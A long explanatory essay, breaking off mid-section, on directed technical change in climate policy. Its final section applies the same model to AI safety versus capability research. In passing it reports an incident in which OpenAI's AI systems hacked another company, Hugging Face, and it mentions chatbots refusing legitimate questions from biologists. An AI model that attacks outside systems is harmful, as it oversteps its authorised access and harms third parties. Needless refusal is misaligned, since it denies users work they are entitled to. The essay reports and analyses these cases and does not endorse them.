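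With learning by doing, the country makes later cuts cheaper by cutting emissions early rather than through research. If each million tonnes it cuts in the first decade lowers the cost of later cuts by 1 percent, it should cut 62 million tonnes that decade, more than if technology never changed.

| | Cuts in the first decade (million tonnes) | Cuts in each later decade (million tonnes) | Cost of the last tonne, first decade | Cost of the last tonne, later decades |
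|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technical change | 50 | 50 | $50 | $50 |
| Research halves later costs | 27.8 | 55.6 | $28 | $28 |
| Early cuts lower later costs | 62 | 47 | $62 | $18 |

In the last row, the country pays $62 for a tonne that it could cut for $18 later. The extra $44 is worth paying because of what the early tonne teaches:

cost of the last tonne today = value of avoiding a tonne of emissions + later savings from learning

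Research lowers the value of avoiding a tonne of emissions, and early cuts bring no savings from learning, so the best early cut is smaller. Learning by doing also lowers that value, but early cuts then make later ones cheaper, so Goulder and Mathai find that the best early cut can be larger or smaller. In the example, if there were only one later decade and 100 million tonnes to cut in total, the best early cut would be 45 million tonnes instead of 50, because there would be fewer later cuts to make cheaper.

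The case for early cuts depends on whether people can learn to improve clean technology without using it. A chemist can test a new battery material before anyone drives an electric car, but manufacturers learn to make batteries with fewer defects only by making a lot of them.

The effect on timing may be small in practice. Goulder and Mathai call it "very weak" in their simulations, though Schwoon and Tol read the learning-by-doing simulations as showing a strong increase in early cuts. The example exaggerates the effect, since few technologies halve the cost of cutting emissions within a decade.

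Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl (2007), in *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy; Interaction Between Environmental Taxes and Innovation Externalities*, relay an objection to Goulder and Mathai's comparison of a future with extra technical progress to one without it. Much of the difference arises because emission cuts become cheaper, whatever the cause. The second row of the table would be the same if costs halved without research, but when the fall in costs depends on research, someone has to start that research early.

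Gerlagh and colleagues also show that the contrast between research and learning by doing depends partly on what governments can pay for. In their model, patents expire, so an inventor profits only if people use the invention before then. If the government can't subsidise clean research separately from other research, the carbon tax has to create that early market. While the clean industry is developing, the tax should then be higher than the damage from emissions alone would justify. Under certain conditions, the best policy is the same as with learning by doing.

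### Why the models use two instruments

The models of Acemoglu and colleagues include research but not learning by doing, so strictly speaking they support early research. The carbon tax then only has to address the damage from current emissions. Goulder (2004), in *Induced technological change and climate policy*, likewise recommends one policy for emissions and another for research.

A carbon tax can also redirect research, but it is an expensive way to do it. In the earlier illustration, the relative profit of clean research had to rise 2.54-fold to attract every scientist. A tax at rate t multiplies that relative profit by (1 + t)^ε, because it shifts sales towards clean inputs by that factor. With ε at 3, the tax has to be about 36 percent, since 1.364³ is about 2.54. Buyers would pay it from the first day, when clean machines are only half as productive as dirty ones. A 154 percent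 subsidy for clean research attracts the same scientists without making anyone buy clean inputs before they have improved.

The tax and the subsidy can be combined. A 20 percent tax multiplies the relative profit by 1.2³, or 1.73, which reduces the necessary subsidy from 154 percent to 47 percent.

Acemoglu and colleagues used their 2012 model to calculate the welfare loss from relying on the tax alone. With ε at 10 and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the tax has to start 40 times higher than it would with a research subsidy, partly because the tax is very low when the two are combined. The table compares the welfare loss from having no research subsidy with the loss from delaying both instruments by ten years.

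| | ε = 10, ρ = 0.1% | ε = 10, ρ = 1.5% | ε = 3, ρ = 0.1% | ε = 3, ρ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax only | 1.02% | 1.66% | 1.92% | 3.15% |
| Ten-year delay of both | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |

The tax-only policy costs less when ε is high, because a small tax (14 percent in the illustration, when ε is 10) is then enough to redirect research. It costs more when the discount rate is high, because the heavy taxes come early. In Acemoglu and colleagues' figures, going without the subsidy costs less than delay only at the low discount rate, although they say it is typically the less costly choice. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, never subsidising clean research is worse than postponing the whole policy by ten years.

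In their 2016 model of American energy firms, Acemoglu and colleagues find that relying on a carbon tax alone costs 1.9 percent of consumption, slightly more than a 50-year delay does. When the tax is combined with a research subsidy, the subsidy is very high in the first few decades and then fades. The tax starts very low, rises for about 130 years to almost 90 percent, and disappears by about year 180. Without the subsidy, the tax climbs above 300 percent. Temperatures eventually rise less under the tax alone, but consumption grows more slowly, especially in the early years.

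The subsidy plays a large role in this model because it changes the direction of research. It doesn't make up for firms doing too little research in general, since the number of researchers is fixed and a subsidy can't increase the total. If carbon did no harm, there would be no reason for a subsidy. The result also holds if the subsidy wastes twice as much money as in the baseline.

A research subsidy can also be too small to work alone. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the federal government had paid for 49 percent of the research at clean American energy firms and 11 percent at dirty ones. Clean firms therefore paid 51 cents of each research dollar and dirty firms 89 cents, a 43 percent discount for clean firms. As the delay estimates showed, that discount doesn't redirect research without a carbon tax, but a 23 percent tax nearly makes up for the shortfall. Ignoring fuel costs, such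 a tax offsets a three-rung lead in dirty technology in the model, so clean research becomes profitable after fewer successes.

The 43 percent subsidy was too low, so this doesn't prove that every subsidy needs a tax. The best constant policy combines a 63 percent subsidy with only a 13 percent tax, and it costs 1 percent of consumption compared with the best flexible policy.

### Equipment that takes time to replace

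A low initial carbon tax doesn't always mean low initial spending on emission cuts. Suppose a country has to insulate 30 million buildings within 30 years, and the cost per building is proportional to the yearly pace, because faster work requires scarcer labour. At a million buildings a year, each costs $10,000, for a total of $300 billion. If the country waits 15 years, it has to insulate two million a year at $20,000 each, for a total of $600 billion. Discounting at 4 percent a year narrows the difference, but waiting still costs $247 billion, compared with $173 billion for starting immediately.

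Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, build a model around this kind of cost, without learning or research. A government's investment in clean equipment reduces emissions now and leaves less to build later, so it can be worth more than the current carbon price. The benefit of having less to build later is larger in sectors that are expensive or slow to clean up. In their simulation, spending $25 to avoid a tonne of emissions in industry can therefore be better than spending $15 in buildings.

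Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared their model with a standard one in which a government can choose any level of cuts each year, regardless of what it did before. They gave both models the same emissions limit and the same total discounted costs. Carbon prices were similar, at $18.60 and $17 a tonne. In the standard model, the government spent $100 billion in the first year and immediately cut emissions by 12 billion tonnes, about 40 percent of the global total. In their own model, it spent $300 billion and cut less than one billion tonnes. The comparison shows that high early spending can go with small early emission cuts, though it covers only 2007 to 2030 and they don't offer it as a recommended policy.

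Schwoon and Tol added a cost of rapid change to Goulder and Mathai's model, and this cost influenced the timing of emission cuts more than technical progress did. Learning by doing had only a small, perhaps negative, effect on early cuts, because the cost of rapid change had already made many cuts happen earlier and further cuts produced less learning.

Another reason to cut emissions early is that investment in polluting equipment, such as coal plants, can be irreversible. Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019) find that when it is, climate policy reduces this investment and so strengthens short-term emission cuts.

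### Reasons for waiting

Discounting makes any early spending less attractive, including spending on research whose benefits are far off. The natural absorption of carbon is a reason to cut emissions later, but not to postpone research.

Better computers, materials and instruments may make clean research easier in ten years. Suppose clean technology in the illustration could then improve by 3 percent a year instead of 2. A government that waits for the new tools reaches parity in year 40, while one that starts now and adopts the tools in year ten reaches it in year 27. Waiting saves the cost of the first ten years of research, so it makes sense if the new tools would let researchers do that work quickly and cheaply.

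A government may also back the wrong technology. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, exactly one of which will work, and a decade of research on either costs $1 billion. A ten-year head start for the one that works is worth $3 billion. Funding one candidate gains $0.5 billion on average and funding both gains $1 billion, so either choice is better than waiting. With ten equally likely candidates, funding even one would lose $0.7 billion on average, so waiting is better if the winner will become obvious without the research. The value of being able to choose later with better information is called option value. It is a weak reason for waiting if people can find out what works only through the research itself.

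Goulder argues that uncertain returns don't remove the case for policy, since the knowledge spillovers and the climate damage remain. But uncertainty does give governments a reason to fund laboratory work on many technologies before installing one of them everywhere, because a mistaken research grant wastes only the grant money, while a poorly chosen power plant may run for decades.

Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, can favour early emission cuts. Cutting too much wastes money if the climate turns out to be less sensitive than feared, but cutting too little may lose the chance to keep carbon concentrations low. The IPCC describes several studies from the 1990s that accounted for this uncertainty and for how slowly equipment changes, while trying to keep a ceiling such as 450 parts per million within reach. They concluded that some future cuts could be brought forward under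 appropriate circumstances.

When a technology does need early buyers, its current price can be a misleading basis for choosing it. Gillingham and Stock (2018) point out that people who buy electric cars increase the demand for charging stations, and more stations make the cars more convenient for later buyers. Such effects can justify policies that look expensive at first. Baldwin and colleagues derive a formula in which the best subsidy depends on how fast a technology's costs fall with use and how fast its use should grow. A government has to estimate both in advance, so it may still choose wrongly.

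Clean research may also draw researchers away from other useful work, which economists call crowding out. If a battery project benefits society by $3 million and its researchers would otherwise have produced $2.5 million of medical advances, the net gain is $0.5 million. Popp's *ENTICE* (2003) added energy research to Nordhaus's DICE model and found that leaving out policy-driven innovation overstates the welfare cost of the best carbon tax by 8.3 percent. According to Schwoon and Tol, Popp's model is one of two in which the savings from research depend on the amount of crowding out.

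Crowding out matters less when the researchers come from dirty technology, as they do in the 2016 model of Acemoglu and colleagues, because people will stop using what those researchers would have improved. The case for a subsidy is weaker when it recruits from medicine or computing. Evidence from the European carbon market is somewhat reassuring, since the firms it regulated didn't reduce their other patenting.

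Finally, the best plan may rely on promises that governments can't keep. Goulder reports that announcing a carbon tax of $25 a ton ten years in advance reduces its discounted economic cost by about a third, because firms have time to prepare. But firms will prepare only if they believe the announcement. The best tax in the 2016 model rises for 130 years, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a government might later prefer to depart from the plan. They assume that the government can commit to the plan, and leave the case where it can't to future research.

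This problem favours research subsidies over promised taxes, because a subsidy pays the researcher now. But a later government can cancel it before clean technology has caught up. If the subsidy in the illustration stops after 20 years, scientists go back to dirty research and the gap widens again. If another government restores it ten years later, clean technology reaches parity in year 55 instead of year 35. If nobody had subsidised clean research in the first 30 years, parity would not come until year 95. The first 20 years of subsidy still bring parity forward by 40 years, because knowledge in the model never goes out of date.

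## What do solar power, batteries and shale gas show?

Governments supported solar power for decades while it cost far more than fossil fuels, and it is now one of the cheapest sources of new electricity. The theory predicts that a long enough subsidy should have this effect. Conversely, clean technology patenting fell after the American shale boom suddenly made natural gas cheaper. Both sequences of events fit the theory, but other causes could explain much of what happened.

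### Solar power since the 1950s

Bell Labs, an American telephone laboratory, built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Early uses included satellites, which had no cheaper source of power. Public research grew after the oil crises of the 1970s, and around 1980 use on Earth overtook use in space, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018).

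| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Yearly output of a typical factory | 1 MW | 13 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Thickness of the silicon | 0.5 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.18 mm |

Governments created most of the market in the later years. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in the 1990s, and from 2000 German law guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, far above the wholesale price. Other countries copied this guarantee, called a feed-in tariff, and Chinese firms built large factories to supply the panels. World solar capacity grew from roughly 1 gigawatt in 2001 to about 100 gigawatts in 2012.

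The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) published the latest official figures in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). The world added 511 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, 315 of them in China, bringing the total to 2,392 gigawatts. Solar electricity cost $44 per megawatt-hour, averaged over a plant's lifetime, 89 percent less than in 2010. More than 90 percent of new large renewable plants produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant.

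Not all of this is technical progress. Module prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built so many factories that they were selling close to the cost of production. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this problem by studying costs instead of prices, but their data end in 2012.

### Batteries

Lithium-ion batteries first reached the market without any climate policy. Stanley Whittingham developed an early lithium battery in the 1970s at Exxon, an oil company, and Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for portable electronics. Phones and laptops then enlarged the market. Large subsidies for electric cars and mass production in China came later.

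Dardour and colleagues put the 2025 cost of a grid battery that can run for four hours at about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, including installation. That is nearly 30 percent less than in 2024 and 95 percent less than in 2010, when the implied cost was about $2,800. In China the cost is already below $70.

In the 2012 model of Acemoglu and colleagues, clean technology doesn't improve until a government supports it. Batteries kept improving because people who wanted lighter laptops paid for some of the research. Even if a government had ignored electric cars throughout the 1990s, better batteries would have been available by the end of the decade. The model therefore overstates the harm from delay where clean technology has other profitable uses.

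### What made solar modules cheaper

Many things about solar modules improved at once, and their effects multiply. A more efficient panel, for example, saves silicon, glass and labour for every watt it produces. Kavlak and colleagues therefore wrote an equation for the cost of a module and split the total fall among its variables. For efficiency, the saving is

saving = average cost over the period × ln(new efficiency / old efficiency)

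The calculation uses a logarithmic average for each part of the cost, and for 1980 to 2001 these averages add up to about $12.30 per watt. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 percent, which saved 12.30 × ln(13/8), or about $6 of the $25 fall.

They then assigned each improvement to a cause. They counted an improvement as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came from repeating routine production. They counted savings from larger factories and bulk buying as economies of scale. The table gives their overall result. The shares for the two shorter periods are calculated from their estimates for each variable.

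| Share of the fall in module cost | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private research | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% |

The last column gives little weight to the years after 2001, because $25 of the $28 fall came before then. But the later fall, from $4.08 to $1.08, brought the price of solar power close to that of fossil fuels. If we weight the two periods by their percentage falls instead, research accounts for about 54 percent and scale for about 30 percent.

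The ranking supports the case for early research, since research mattered most when solar power was furthest behind. Learning by doing has a small share partly because its definition is narrow. Kavlak and colleagues count the move to larger and thinner silicon wafers as research, but acknowledge that factory experience may also have contributed to it.

Economies of scale don't have to accumulate over time as a knowledge stock does. A country that had ignored solar power until 2012 could have built a 1,000-megawatt factory without first working up from 1 megawatt, if it had buyers for the panels and could purchase the equipment. Each year of delay would therefore have postponed this part of the cost reduction by less than the two years in the model.

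Other industries also contributed. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used silicon wafers that computer chip makers had rejected, and they borrowed methods for growing and slicing crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such outside developments explain at most 23 percent of the fall in cost.

They attribute about 60 percent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, such as feed-in tariffs. This figure consists of all the scale and learning effects plus half the research effect, because private companies paid for roughly half of the research. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would still be about 30 percent. However, both figures rest on the assumption that no comparable market would have existed without the policies, which their cost equation can't test.

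### What cost curves can and can't prove

The cost of many technologies falls by a similar percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Economists call this an experience curve. The cost of solar modules has fallen about 20 percent per doubling since the 1970s. At that rate, a hundredfold increase, which is 6.6 doublings, would cut costs to 0.8^6.6, or 23 percent, of their starting level. Between 2001 and 2012, solar capacity grew about a hundredfold and module costs dropped to 26 percent of their starting level.

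Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used trends like this to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. They tested the method on more than 50 technologies by using older data to predict costs that were already known. They conclude that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping a fossil-fuel system, even without counting climate damage. If so, delaying the switch would forgo some of those savings.

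That conclusion is more favourable to early action than those of the models in the previous sections, where switching slows growth for decades. But the forecasts in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* give the cost if the world installs a certain amount of a technology. To count the fall in cost as a benefit of installing more, we have to assume that installation causes the fall.

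An experience curve can appear without any such effect. Suppose advances in the chip industry reduce the cost of solar panels by 10 percent a year, however many panels people buy, while total production grows by 40 percent a year. Production then doubles about every two years, and the cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling. Forecasts based on this curve would be accurate as long as both trends continued. But a government that paid to double production would not make the cost fall any faster.

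Causation can also run the other way, because cheaper panels attract more buyers. Dardour and colleagues include both directions in their projections, with separate estimates for each region. The installed cost of solar power fell by 15 percent with each doubling of capacity in Brazil, 22 percent in China and 49 percent in Europe. Europe's figure is probably higher because panels trade worldwide, so Europeans benefited from Chinese factories while their own capacity doubled fewer times, rather than because Europeans learn faster.

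Kavlak and colleagues provide stronger evidence than a curve because they identify physical changes, such as thinner silicon. Policy probably caused much of the fall in costs after 2001. When the module alone cost $4 per watt, few people with a grid connection would have bought solar panels without a subsidy, and the satellite market was too small to justify a 1,000-megawatt factory. It is much less certain how far costs would have fallen with smaller subsidies, or with the same money spent on research.

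### When a fossil fuel gets cheaper

Shale gas is natural gas trapped in rock. Companies extract it by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock with high-pressure fluid. American production rose more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018. In *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024) study how this growth affects emissions immediately and over the rest of the century.

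In their model, electricity comes from coal, gas or clean sources, which are substitutes for one another. Cheaper gas displaces coal, which emits more carbon, but also some clean energy. It also makes energy as a whole cheaper, so people use more. For a 1 percent improvement in gas extraction, the percentage change in emissions is

extraction's share of the cost of gas power × [ε × (m − g) + g × (λ + (1 − λ) × Ω)]

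Here g is gas's share of energy sales, m is its share of emissions, λ measures how easily other inputs replace energy, and Ω is energy's share of the economy. Suppose extraction makes up half the cost of gas power, g is 30 percent, m is 20 percent, ε is 2, λ is 0.5 and Ω is 5 percent. The bracket is then −0.20 + 0.16, so emissions fall slightly. If gas were dirty enough to make m 27 percent, the bracket would be −0.06 + 0.16, and emissions would rise.

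Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the shale gas boom cut the carbon emitted per unit of US electricity by 11.5 percent, but total emissions from electricity by only about 4.5 percent. The difference implies that people used about 8 percent more electricity than they would have without the boom.

The boom also changes which research is profitable. Coal and gas plants use many of the same parts, so research on them counts as one field in the model. Suppose extraction and the power plant each make up half the cost of gas power, and extraction becomes twice as productive. Gas power becomes 25 percent cheaper. If ε is 2, its sales rise by a third relative to clean energy, and makers of power plant equipment receive two-thirds of each dollar of sales instead of half. Improving gas plants becomes 78 percent more profitable relative to clean research. If coal and gas plants were equally profitable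 to improve before the boom, fossil research as a whole becomes 39 percent more profitable.

Because fields can get crowded in this model, some researchers stay in clean research. If the chance of success falls with the square root of the number of researchers in a field, the ratio of clean to fossil researchers roughly halves in the example.

In this model, a gas boom always delays the switch to clean energy and can also prevent it, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a fossil-fuel trap. The boom causes a trap if the economy was heading for zero emissions and clean technology is now too far behind to catch up, given the support it gets.

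In the main estimates, the boom raises American emissions from electricity by 30 to 35 percent by 2100. Policy determines whether the country falls into a trap. If support for clean energy stays at its 2006 to 2020 level, it does, and the boom lowers welfare by 1.5 percent. The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law with large subsidies for clean energy, would avoid the trap if it were permanent and reduce the welfare loss to about 0.4 percent, though clean research would still be lower for decades. With higher carbon taxes and larger clean subsidies, the boom would have made the country better off. Long-run emissions rise because nobody offsets the boom's effect on research, rather than because gas displaces coal.

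### The fall in clean patenting

Renewable energy's share of American patent applications fell from 1.9 percent in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. Over the same period, American inventors went from filing 2,955 clean energy applications a year to 860, including those for nuclear power and biofuels. Renewable patents also fell relative to fossil-fuel patents in Canada, France and Germany.

To test whether gas prices were responsible, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 32 countries between 1978 and 2016. When a country's gas price was 10 percent higher, its ratio of clean to fossil-fuel patents two years later was about 2.5 percent higher. The comparison controls for worldwide changes, lasting differences between countries, income, energy use and public research spending.

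This effect is probably too small for shale gas to be the only cause of the decline. At that rate, halving the price of gas would lower the ratio by about 16 percent, whereas clean applications by American inventors fell by 71 percent. The two figures measure different things, though, and the link with prices is stronger if the comparison includes worldwide changes.

Acemoglu and colleagues call their results correlations and discuss other explanations for the fall in clean patenting. Public research spending didn't fall in the same way. Cheap Chinese solar panels may have discouraged inventors elsewhere, but American wind patents fell too, and so did clean patenting in China. Inventors may also have used up the easier ideas. Clean patenting fell in France and Germany, which don't produce shale gas, so a cause unrelated to gas could have affected every country. But European inventors may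 depend on the American market, and gas also became more plentiful in Europe in these years.

Solar power kept getting cheaper while clean patenting fell. Much of the saving after 2001 came from larger factories, which helps explain this. If the lost research matters, the effect will appear once manufacturers can't save much more by building bigger factories. Kavlak and colleagues recommend public research for this reason, including research on materials other than silicon.

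### Can support end now?

In the 2012 model, a government can stop subsidising clean research once clean technology is ahead. The United States began something like a test of this in 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restricted the tax incentives for clean energy and set earlier end dates for those for wind and solar power. Acemoglu and colleagues had assumed permanent support in their more hopeful scenario, but it lasted about three years. Their model implies that the trap is again a risk.

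Clean energy isn't clearly cheaper than gas in the United States. Dardour and colleagues put the cost of electricity from new plants at about $40 per megawatt-hour for onshore wind, $53 for gas and $62 for solar. Solar power costs nearly twice as much in the United States as in China because of permit delays, waits for grid connections and higher costs for everything except the panels. More research on panels would do little to solve most of these problems. In Germany, Italy and Japan, where gas is expensive, electricity from new gas plants costs close to $100 per megawatt-hour.

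A megawatt-hour of solar power at noon is also not a full substitute for one from a gas plant in the evening. Even at sunny sites, solar electricity with enough panels and batteries to supply power 95 percent of the time cost $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in 2025. That is down from more than $100 in 2020, but still no cheaper than American gas. Clean energy can therefore be ahead of fossil fuels for a country's first solar plants and behind for its last ones, which a model with a single technology gap can't represent.

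American buyers can also benefit from foreign research, however. China has more than 90 percent of the world's capacity for making solar equipment, compared with about 2 percent in the United States. In the main version of the shale gas model, an economy's technology improves only through its own scientists. The 2009 version of the theory, in which a region without a climate policy eventually copies another region's clean machines, may describe this situation better. The United States would then be the region that copies, as long as tariffs don't keep the machines out.

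China also reduced its support in 2025, when it replaced guaranteed prices for new wind and solar plants with market prices, though provinces offer contracts that partly protect owners if prices fall. Such protection matters because almost all the cost of a solar plant comes at the start. Investors ask for roughly twice the return when a plant has to sell at market prices instead of under a long-term contract. According to research that Dardour and colleagues cite, a good contract can lower the cost of electricity by 30 to 40 percent. Clean technology may therefore no longer need a subsidy but still need a price guarantee, a problem that does not arise in the 2012 model.

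The record amount of solar power built worldwide in 2025 is weak evidence about whether clean energy can do without support, because developers planned many of the plants before the rules changed. Investment in clean technology factories has fallen by about half since 2023. Dardour and colleagues attribute this to the American cuts and to China's efforts to reduce its surplus of solar factories, so some of the fall would have been sensible under any policy.

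The next few years will be hard to interpret too. A shortage of gas turbines has roughly doubled the cost of building a gas plant, to about $2,400 per kilowatt in the United States, and fuel prices jumped in Asia and Europe when the Strait of Hormuz closed in early 2026. Both events help clean energy just as support for it is ending, so if American solar and wind construction holds up, expensive gas may be the reason. The theory's prediction is about research, and changes in research are slow to appear in patent records. Acemoglu and colleagues, writing in 2024, could use patent records only up to 2016 because later ones were incomplete.

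## Does the clean and dirty model fit AI safety and capability research?

The model of clean and dirty technology fits AI best where a safer system and a less safe one compete to do the same job. Much safety research instead improves a system that a company is building anyway, the way a filter improves a coal plant. In the 2012 model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a temporary subsidy can permanently redirect research toward clean energy, but not toward filters.

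### The model's terms in AI

| In the climate model | In AI |
|---|---|
| Dirty knowledge stock | What researchers know about making systems more capable, such as model designs and training methods |
| Clean knowledge stock | What they know about making systems reliable and controllable, such as tests for dangerous behaviour |
| Technology gap | Performance of the best system divided by that of the best system that meets a chosen safety standard |
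| Extra cost of clean energy | Safety tax |
| Damage from emissions | Accidents, misuse and loss of human control |
| Carbon tax | A charge on risky uses, or liability for the harm they cause |
| Research subsidy | Public or charitable money for safety research |

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an AI system safely. Suppose a company's best coding agent finishes 80 percent of its tasks, but the best one that meets the safety standard finishes 64 percent. The technology gap is the ratio of the two, 1.25, and the lost performance is part of the company's safety tax. A later launch or a second team of testers would add to the tax. Comparing the number of researchers in the two fields wouldn't measure the gap, because it doesn't measure how well a safe product works.

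Damage is the hardest part of the model to apply to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but AI risk has no comparable unit. In *Economics and AI Risk*, Siegmann (2023) suggests that forecasts could help AI policy as Nordhaus's DICE model helped climate policy, but warns that AI may develop faster and less predictably than the climate changes, and that much more scientific disagreement is likely to remain. The harm also falls on different people, since some AI failures hurt the customer first, while nearly all the damage from one driver's emissions falls on others.

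### Rival designs

Customers can often switch between AI systems quickly, so the elasticity of substitution between rival systems, ε, is probably high. If the safer of two systems costs 10 percent more for the same work, its sales in the model are 1.1^(1−ε) times those of its rival, or 83 percent when ε is 3 and 42 percent when ε is 10. Higher sales attract more research, so the less safe system improves faster and the safety tax grows. An early lead can then persist, as the combustion engine's did.

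Something similar may have happened in nuclear power. Heavy water reactors at first had lower running costs than light water reactors and were probably safer, according to *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024). But the developers of nuclear submarines chose light water reactors. Private companies then built on that work for their power stations, and the other designs fell behind.

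In AI, a system whose reasoning people can inspect might compete in a similar way with a more capable one whose reasoning they can't. If the inspectable system started behind, the argument for early battery research would apply fairly directly. However, the two would probably share chips, data and many training methods, and path dependence is weaker when knowledge spreads between fields.

### Products that need both

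Suppose an AI agent does 100-step office tasks, and a customer pays $100 for each task it finishes and nothing for the others. If the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes 37 percent of its tasks and earns $37 per attempt on average. A year of capability research would let it do work worth 20 percent more, while a year of reliability research would halve its error rate.

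| Errors per step | Earnings per attempt now | After capability research | After reliability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $37 | $44 | $61 |
| 0.1% | $90 | $109 | $95 |

Reliability research is more profitable than capability research while the agent makes many mistakes, and less profitable once it makes few. Capability and reliability are complements here, so profit-seeking companies research whichever lags, as in the climate model when ε is below 1. If all safety research were like this, it would need no subsidy, and companies would make up for a late start out of self-interest.

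Technologies can involve both substitutes and complements. Petrol and electric cars are substitutes, but the motor and brakes in each car are complements. Likewise, two AI agents can compete for the same customers while each needs to be both capable and reliable.

### Failures that customers don't notice

Drivers have much less reason to pay for a cleaner exhaust than for better brakes, because brake failure puts them in direct danger. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, uses the term "safety loop" for the process by which danger leads to safer products. The loop works well when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk. For example, three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen argues that the loop often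 works poorly when harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear, or is hard to measure.

Refrigerators show both sides of this. Early ones used ammonia, which is poisonous, and manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safer for people in the kitchen. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer. A buyer gained almost nothing from choosing a refrigerator without them, so only government regulation moved the industry to more expensive alternatives.

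Customers will pay for research that stops an AI legal assistant from inventing court cases, because a lawyer who cites a made-up case may be in trouble within days. Research that stops a chatbot from helping someone design a dangerous virus mostly protects people who never bought the product. The customers most likely to notice it are biologists whose legitimate questions the chatbot refuses to answer. The complements result therefore applies to the first kind of research but not the second.

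Publicity can give AI companies a commercial reason to prevent harm to outsiders. After OpenAI's AI systems hacked Hugging Face, another company, the attention probably gave AI companies a stronger commercial reason to prevent another attack. But we can't rely on publicity to create that incentive in time when the first visible case of a failure is a catastrophe.

### Solar panels, filters and seat belts

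Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues take low-emission energy as their model and argue that research funders and regulators can sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive, if they can foresee the effects and influence the timing.

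*Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Sandberg partly based on that paper, distinguishes three kinds of helpful technology. A substitute, such as solar power, does the same job as the risky technology with less risk. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture modifies a coal plant. A defensive technology, such as a seat belt, protects people from the danger without removing it. In AI, a system that replaces a less inspectable one and is easier to inspect would be a substitute. Training a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, usually called alignment, is a safety technology. Software that repairs security holes before an AI system can exploit them is a defensive technology.

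The 2012 argument for a temporary subsidy applies only when the clean technology can substitute for the dirty one. Research that prevents a chatbot from helping someone make a virus is more like the chimney filter. It doesn't attract many customers however far it advances, so it needs permanent funding or a rule that makes companies use the results.

Sandberg gives a different reason to start early, which is that safety features often do little when engineers add them late. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. The military resented the locks and was slow to adopt them, and it may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. This is path dependence in the design of a system and the habits of an organisation, and it can occur even if safety research doesn't build on itself.

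Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often mixed. AI is one of these, but Sandberg considers the case for putting alignment ahead of capability very clear. Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies reduce risk. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help control the dangers of nanotechnology. Sandberg answers that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad, but they disagree less about what makes it safer.

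### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI systems do what people want, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Because capability and reliability are complements, safety work that succeeds in this way raises sales and brings more money into capability research. Nielsen, among others, argues that some alignment work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence and may have done harm.

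One reply is that relative progress matters more than speed. If a project brings a safety method forward by a year and the systems that need it forward by three months, developers have the method nine months earlier relative to those systems. This is true for the problem the method solves, but there is now three months less to work on every problem the project doesn't help with. If there are nine of those, all equally important, the total loss is 27 months against a gain of nine. Adding up months like this is crude, but it shows why a narrow method with a large commercial benefit can do more harm than good.

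AI companies often argue that they have to build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this for aligning a particular system, but objects that the same progress helps others build capable systems that nobody has aligned.

A charity or government should therefore be wary of paying for safety research that also makes products better. Companies have a reason to fund that work themselves, and it also increases capability. Outside funding is easier to justify for research that protects third parties and doesn't speed up capability much.

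### The safety tax as AI advances

In the climate model, the extra cost of clean energy depends only on the gap between clean and dirty technology. If both improve by 10 percent, the extra cost stays the same. A safety tax may also depend on how capable AI systems have become.

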